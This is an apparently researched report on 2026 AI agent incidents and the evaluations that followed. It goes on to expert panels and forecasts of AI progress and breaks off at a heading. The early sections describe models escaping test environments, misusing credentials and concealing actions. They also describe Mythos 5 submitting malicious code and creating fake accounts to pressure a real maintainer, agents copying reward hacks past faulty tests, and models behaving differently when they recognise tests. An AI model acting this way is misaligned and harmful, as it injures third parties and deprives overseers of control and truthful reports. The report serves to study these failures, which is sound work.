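Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, reports that the six cases OpenAI published in September involved unreleased models in training and evaluation. The models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. In an August report on the events before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said that agents had escaped restricted test environments, worked together and tampered with company systems. Some had tried to conceal what they were doing, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI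 Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026).

People outside the company were affected too. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

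The most plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning rewarded cheating that the graders missed. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wrote in September that there was reason to believe this had happened at OpenAI. The hospital case shows how it could happen, since the automated grader did not consistently flag the model's behaviour.

OpenAI says it has since strengthened its security, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs. These measures are meant to reduce models' opportunities to cause harm and the reward they get for it. But they rely partly on AI models to judge other models, and in the October case the model doing the grading misbehaved.

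### What happened in the UK test

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents escaped containment. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, but they reached real systems in four cases because a testing partner had mistakenly given them internet access. AISI deliberately connected its test to the internet.

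AISI asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. It did not tell them to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Cyber Daily reports that AISI set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that AISI thought this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

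Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

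During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", so it might have believed they were fictional. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted the malicious code. A simulator responded to each of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers edited the summary of the run so far to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

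After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with 16 edits, it continued or prepared an attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still did one or the other in 3 of 25 runs, so a false belief about the maintainer cannot fully explain its behavior.

Mythos 5 often justified itself with poor arguments. It treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the person was a planted character, although many real programmers use them. In 12% of its answers to a direct question about the maintainer, it took the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

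They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions help them finish a task, whether or not the evidence supports those conclusions. This remains a hypothesis because they had little information about the training. They note that Anthropic found a similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning during one of the company's own incidents. Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed that incident because the reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

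### The same temptation for eight models

To test whether the problem was specific to one model or situation, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack an uninvolved third party. Each model attempted every exercise two to five times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

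| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
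| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters because practical obstacles protect people only until a model learns to overcome them. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so its lack of attacks is less reassuring than Claude Opus 5.5's.

Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 independent runs, but its true attack rate on such exercises could still be as high as about 1%. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because about three quarters of its runs hit the text limit before reaching the planned end.

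### Why recognising a test weakens the evidence

Tests can exaggerate or hide the danger when a model recognises that it is being tested. The model may attack targets it identifies as simulated more readily than it would attack real people, or it may behave better than usual because it detects that someone is checking its behaviour.

In AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it acts as people intend, in just 2% of runs. The newer Claude models suspected this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models behave better in general or only recognise such tests better.

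Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the runs it believes are real work and never in runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, evaluators will measure a misconduct rate of 1%. If its successor recognises 99%, they will measure 0.2%. The successor will look five times safer, although its behaviour in real work is the same.

Bad behaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour. In another study, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised the test. A model's statement that its targets are fictional doesn't excuse an attack, because models sometimes say this during real work. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

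### How cheating spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, and an agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat after seeing a teammate's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Most used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests in any way, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could open a file showing their teammates' code, usually automatically labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The results in the table come from separate experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna.

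| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| The problem and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, and the results support both. The first is apparent approval, since agents copied the same cheat more often when it was labelled "accepted". The second is that a teammate's cheat was the only example of code that passed, because every honest solution failed the faulty test. This would explain why many agents also copied rejected cheats.

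In 12 networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see six neighbours' unlabelled code. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, the overall share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

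Warnings worked best when given early. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted the cheat. Cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

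Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that Claude models behave better in general, because another study Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The experiments are strong evidence that the same model can behave very differently depending on what its teammates do. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens in real work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with a broken test. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would stop many cheats from gaining approval.

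### Does good behaviour carry over?

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good behaviour to generalise. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) found that it sometimes does. They trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma.

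Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. This suggests that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than training it to give the right response.

Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, later gave a less encouraging judgement. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that suitable training can generalise broadly, while Lindsey described what often happens.

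The replays of the UK incident look like a case of poor generalisation. Mythos 5 could usually identify the attack as wrong once it had enough evidence, but this judgement did not determine its actions in the middle of a long, difficult task. A model's answers to ethical questions are therefore weak evidence of how it will act as an agent. The experiments on fictional dilemmas don't show whether the better training would close this gap.

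### Is misconduct becoming more common?

The record shows more incidents and more disclosure, but it doesn't establish that agents misbehave in a growing share of runs. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* counts 698 incidents from public transcripts and reports a fivefold rise in six months. If the use of agents doubled in that time and people became two and a half times as likely to publish what went wrong, the count would rise fivefold with no change in the agents' behaviour.

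Such counts also depend on who publishes incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. OpenAI at first chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. It considered the case similar to others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Outside researchers then published the details and later found that the agents had been active on more websites.

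Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million of the company's own transcripts. Anthropic then looked more closely at the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the four break-ins it already knew about and nothing else as serious. That is about one break-in per 2.3 million closely reviewed transcripts, but many of those runs may have offered little opportunity for a break-in, and a single search can't show a trend.

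Giving successive models the same test is a better way to measure change. In AISI's simulated attacks, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Claude models, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 1% or less in later models. In a separate analysis, UK AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in hacking evaluations, but it saw no clear trend as models became more capable. It concluded that training methods matter a great deal, as well as ability.

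These results make a steady, industry-wide rise in misconduct unlikely, though it may be increasing in some model families. To settle the question, companies would need to report serious incidents per million runs, defining incidents the same way and searching for them equally hard each time.

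## What do international expert panels conclude?

International expert panels agree that AI is improving quickly but unevenly, and that methods for testing and controlling it are falling behind. They are much less sure what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a range of outcomes plausible by 2030, from a standstill in progress to AI that surpasses people at cognitive work. Several of its figures were out of date within months, but its warnings about how to interpret such figures have held up well.

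### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 commissioned a shared scientific account of what general-purpose AI can do and what could go wrong. Yoshua Bengio chairs the project. According to an encyclopaedia article, *International AI Safety Report*, the first edition appeared on 29 January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. More than 100 contributed to the second edition, which appeared in February 2026.

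A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to an advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of the panel. Panel members give only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to change. The 29 nations include China but not the United States, where the leading AI companies are based.

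The report is meant to help governments with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": acting early risks locking in rules that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave people unprotected. It makes no policy recommendations. The second edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the first also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

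### How the verdict on pace has changed

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report treated slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as all possible. By that autumn, its leaders thought one report a year was too few, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They published a first "Key Update" on 15 October 2025. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio says capabilities had evolved "rapidly and consistently" in the nine months since the first edition. On 25 November, AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) announced another update, about managing risks rather than the pace of progress.

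In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that events had mostly followed the rapid path. Agents could "reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. That implies a doubling time of 7.6 months or less, in line with the METR trend on which the half-hour figure is based. "Reliably" means about 80% of the time, a rate they consider probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions.

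The experts call AI capabilities "jagged" because models that answer expert-level science questions may miscount the objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement can derail an agent's whole task. In one study they cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results often overstate how useful a model will be in practice.

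The panels find "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely" for AI. They don't expect physical limits to stop the growth of computing before 2030. By then, the largest training runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, which the panels think the United States can probably supply. Chip shortages also look manageable. The panels are less sure about funding. A leading training run has already cost about $500 million, the next generation could cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and investors might lose patience if revenue disappoints.

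A UN panel published figures in July that put the yearly revenue of leading AI companies at more than $70 billion, up from about $2 billion in 2023. The largest cloud companies were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026, about five times as much as in 2023. The AI companies' revenue was still less than a tenth of that investment, although the cloud companies also build for other customers.

### Four scenarios for 2030

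The OECD worked with the writers on four scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | How it could come about | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Bigger training runs stop paying off, or investment falls sharply | Speed of airliners after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that still learns new skills poorly | Current methods bring smaller and smaller gains | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
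| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computing keeps growing, and developers overcome today's limits | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and learns as it works | Breakthroughs, and AI that contributes more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

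Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and give no probabilities. This accurately reflects the current uncertainty, but it also means that almost no outcome could prove them wrong.

The first scenario is now partly out of date. It assumes that AI abilities in 2030 will still be close to those of late 2025, but models have already moved well beyond that level on software and mathematics tests. The rest of the scenario could still prove right, since models show little sign of learning from experience.

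Whether the third scenario comes true depends heavily on which tasks count. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours on METR's tests, two more doublings would bring that horizon to 160 hours, or about a month of work. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that would happen in spring 2027.

On real research tasks at OpenAI, however, the 50% horizon is only a little over two hours, so reaching a month would take more than six doublings. Agents would reach that point in autumn 2028 at the same fast pace, or in summer 2030 with a seven-month doubling time. The available data on ordinary work cover only a few months, too short a period to tell which pace is right.

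### What 2026 has overtaken

The February edition used evidence published before December 2025. The table sets some of its statements against later evidence.

| February 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents complete half-hour programming tasks about 80% of the time | About seven hours on METR's tests by September, estimated from GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon |
| At the current rate, agents will do programming tasks lasting several days by 2030 | At METR's latest pace, agents would reach three working days in spring 2027 |
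| Experts see a 50% chance that AI will score 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030 | The best score on the benchmark's first three tiers reached 88% in 2026 |
| Reliable automation of long or complex tasks "remains infeasible" | Agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days |
| At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week | More than a billion by July |

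The first row shows how quickly a trend can mislead. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. If horizons had doubled every seven months from then, they would have reached seven hours around the end of 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached that level about 15 months earlier. This gap is approximate because METR changed its tasks in between and the figure for Astra is an estimate.

But even half an hour is too high an estimate for ordinary work at OpenAI and Google. The warning about the evaluation gap has therefore held up much better than the number that came with it. The warning that models increasingly recognise tests has also held up, as newer models did so in AISI's simulated attacks.

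The judgement on loss of control is harder to assess. Bengio and colleagues define this as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and wrote that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. OpenAI's agents have since escaped test environments and concealed what they were doing. These incidents don't meet the definition, because the company regained control. But the agents used some of the relevant abilities outside the laboratory, whereas the February evidence came mostly from experiments.

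### The UN panel's broader view

The UN General Assembly created a second body in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI.

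The panel covers many more topics than the International AI Safety Report, including health, education, farming, jobs, human rights and child safety. It also gives more attention to benefits and to countries that don't build leading models. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it does not address autonomous weapons or the military side of biological and chemical risks.

The UN panel goes a little further on pace, finding that improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". It cites the change of pace in 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and in METR's time horizons. It also describes the field as heading "ultimately" towards self-improving systems, without giving a date or a probability. Bengio and colleagues had treated that outcome as one scenario among several.

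The two panels' agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both rely on METR and Epoch AI for their main measures of progress. Bengio and the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir also worked on both reports, and the UN panel cites the February edition for several of its claims. The UN report therefore shows that a more diverse group found the same evidence persuasive, but it doesn't confirm that evidence with new measurements.

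The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes that science can't guarantee AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. Existing oversight methods can't reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. The central warning on the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards can't keep pace with capabilities. Bengio made a similar point about the risk of catastrophe in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

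The panel could not reach confident conclusions about AI's effect on employment or productivity, or about how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. On jobs, it contrasts a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect. Looking at several countries makes a panel less likely to mistake one country's experience for a general rule, although most of the studies it draws on come from rich countries.

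Critics quickly questioned the panel's independence and its language. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel never explains how it secures and demonstrates its independence. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, objects that the panel documents how few companies control AI but then mildly calls the result a "divide" between countries. Salvaggio (2026) criticises wording that hides the people behind the technology in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, though he praises a passage that blames harm mainly on decisions about design and use. None of these objections concerns the panel's assessment of how fast AI is advancing.

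### A more sceptical survey in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published an earlier assessment in March 2025, the report of its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. The panel, led by then AAAI president Francesca Rossi, also surveyed researchers. Among 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

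This sounds more sceptical than the later panels, but respondents were judging only whether current methods would be enough, not how fast AI would improve or when general intelligence might arrive. Someone who expected rapid progress from new methods could also have answered "unlikely". That expectation would fit the successive S-curves that Ge and colleagues describe.

It also isn't obvious what counted as a current approach. The first reasoning models had come out only six months earlier, so some respondents might have considered reinforcement learning on checkable problems a current approach, while others might have considered it new.

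The majority may still be right, because AI still falls short at judgement and at learning on the job. But since then, models have gone from completing half-hour programming tasks to week-long ones, mostly because companies extended methods they were already using or developing in early 2025. Doubts about whether AI would reach general intelligence were therefore a poor guide to how much it could improve without it.

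### What a consensus report is good for

A consensus report is most useful when people with very different expectations accept the same statement. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI research might accelerate itself, and Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised when models fell short on METR's harder tasks, both helped write the February edition. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a more ordinary technology, were senior advisers. If such a group states without qualification that pre-release safety testing has become harder, a government has good reason to take it seriously.

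Even then, readers can't tell which experts agree with which findings. The February edition does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or of anyone else involved, and members of the UN panel affirm only "broad" agreement with its findings. When Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree about whether automated research will greatly speed up progress, they rarely say how many hold each view. The AAAI's figure of 76% is more informative here, whatever the question's faults.

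Cautious words are also hard to check later. The UN's climate panel defines such words with numbers; "likely", for example, means a chance of at least 66%. The AI panels have no such scale for their own judgements. "Potentially accelerating" could mean a chance of 30% or 90%, and readers will tend to assume the number they already believe.

The report by Bengio and colleagues contains some inconsistent figures despite review by a hundred experts. They write that if algorithms keep improving at the upper end of current estimates, models could need 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030 for the same capability. But the upper end is sixfold a year, which would cut the compute needed almost 1,300-fold over four years. A 10- to 100-fold cut requires an improvement of only about 1.8- to 3.2-fold a year, near the lower end of the estimates. They also give two very different figures for how much training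 compute could grow by 2030, 125-fold and about 3,000-fold. At the fivefold yearly growth they cite, these correspond to three and five years of growth.

Government backing gives these panels influence, but it can make it harder for them to speak plainly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes this as the main dilemma for any body that links science to policy. Responding to governments' priorities earns a panel their trust, but scientists trust a panel that is free to present unwelcome evidence. The two AI panels avoid part of the problem by not recommending policies, leaving governments to decide how to respond to the evidence.

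Delay does more harm in AI than in most fields. The UN panel's next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027, ten months after its first report came out. At METR's latest pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about sevenfold in that time. The UN panel handles old results sensibly in one case, by describing published scores on AI research tasks as a floor for what current models can do.

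Shorter publications help more. The panel can issue briefs on urgent topics, and it responded to the Hugging Face breach in September, two months afterward, rather than waiting until 2027. It warned about agents that get past the controls on their tests, as reported in International Business Times UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

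## What do surveys and forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

Forecasts of when AI will take over most intellectual work differ by more than twenty years. In spring 2026, the median expert on a large panel expected this to happen around 2050. In November, a small group called the AI Futures Project forecast that AI will probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027. The two forecasts cover different milestones and were made at different times, but they differ mostly because the forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will spread from software and research to other work. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress on tests, though some prominent forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred.

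### The panel that expects AGI around 2050

The later date comes mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters (people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public. They answered this round between 20 April and 11 May.

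The panel defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote instead describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

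The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes this happens. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. The right-hand column below multiplies the experts' probability for each date by 80%. The results are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers.

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
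|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Without the condition, the chance reaches one half only in the late 2050s.

The range from 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure a typical expert is. Experts also disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts.

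Asking when the panel will agree that AI has met the definition complicates the forecast, because people may take years to accept that it has. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised an earlier question that asked what share of panelists would choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best description of 2030. Someone who answers "30% will choose rapid" might be certain that the panel will split that way, or might see a 30% chance that everyone will choose it. The critic also objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI. The 2026 question asks for a probability, which removes the ambiguity about percentages, but its answers still combine a forecast about AI with a forecast about how other panelists will judge it.

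The panel has slowly raised its estimate of AI's impact by 2040, which it rates on a ten-point scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a group's average can change just because different people answer. These averages cover only people who answered both times, so they reflect real changes of mind.

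### Why Anthropic's staff expect so much more than the public

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and US adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do today.

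According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults who had signed up for its online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments and did not weight their answers.

The staff are a heavily selected group, because people who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to apply to an AI company and stay there. Employees also benefit if the company succeeds. But they use the strongest models every day, so they may know something the public doesn't. The survey can't separate these explanations, so 91% is a poor estimate of what well-informed people in general believe.

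The 39% figure for the public is also imperfect because the analysis left out "don't know" answers, which between 12% and 21% of adults gave to each question. Counting them would lower the figure to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose to 44%.

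The gap is just as wide on people's own work. Employed Americans expected AI to be able to do 28% of their working hours by 2030, on average, compared with 75% among Anthropic's staff. Anthropic put each person's answers into an economic model. The median result for growth in American output in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Respondents didn't forecast growth themselves, so they might not agree with these numbers.

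Making a single Nobel-level discovery is much easier than beating professionals in every office job, so someone could expect the discovery by 2030 and AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

### When the wording moved the answer by decades

The best-known example of a wording effect comes from the research group AI Impacts, which in autumn 2023 surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date for a 50% chance of fully automating every occupation was 2116.

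Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap between the two milestones is hard to explain. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping certain jobs, such as the priesthood, even if machines could do them better, or may not have thought carefully about the questions. It adds that expertise in one kind of algorithm doesn't make someone good at forecasting the whole field.

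The survey predates reasoning models, so its dates are now mainly of historical interest. But differences in the wording of the question shifted the forecasts by three times the 23 years between 2027 and 2050.

### How the AI Futures Project builds its forecast

The AI Futures Project became known for a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later, because AGI could also arrive in any of many later years. The group now forecasts three milestones:

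| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI does virtually every task better than top human experts, and can automate all white-collar work |

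Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained in August how they date the first milestone. Their simplest method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers now (u). It assumes that the gain, u − 1, doubles every d months until the speed-up reaches the level that defines an Automated Coder (U):

months to go = d × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a target speed-up of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain (the speed-up minus 1). The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date moves when one of his estimates changes.

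| Assumptions | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | About March 2030 |

Cutting the present gain by four fifths delays the milestone by only a year, while a doubling time twice as long delays it by almost two. The doubling time is also hard to estimate, because much of the evidence comes from surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported that their speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The trend may still be roughly right if staff exaggerate by the same proportion each time, but it will be too steep if they have started to exaggerate more.

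The full forecast also uses METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and each author weighs the three methods differently. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. For their medians, all three authors assumed that companies would go as fast as technically possible.

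### Why the group moved to 2027

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, was the biggest reason for the next change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

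All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They combined several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
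| Extend the growth in self-reported speed-ups | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations in which AI makes progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because they all rely heavily on information from Anthropic. The last method is also the most fragile. Lifland and colleagues used a computer model to simulate many possible futures and kept the few that matched METR's estimate. This is reasonable if the model is sound and the world turned out to be one of its unlikely cases. But most simulations may also have missed the estimate because the model itself is wrong, and then the ones they kept may be no better at predicting 2027 than the rest. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions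 about the cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts the self-reported speed-ups. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2, and estimated that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Tadepalli converts these figures into a speed-up of about 1.3x, far below the 7x he had used earlier for Anthropic. The speed-up compared with having no AI must be larger, because GPT-5.2 is already useful.

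In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes an intermediate position, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though, not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

The assumption of no slowdown matters more as the forecast dates get closer and governments discuss limits. Suppose the chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 45%, which makes the milestone less likely than not, even though nothing about the technology has changed.

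### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

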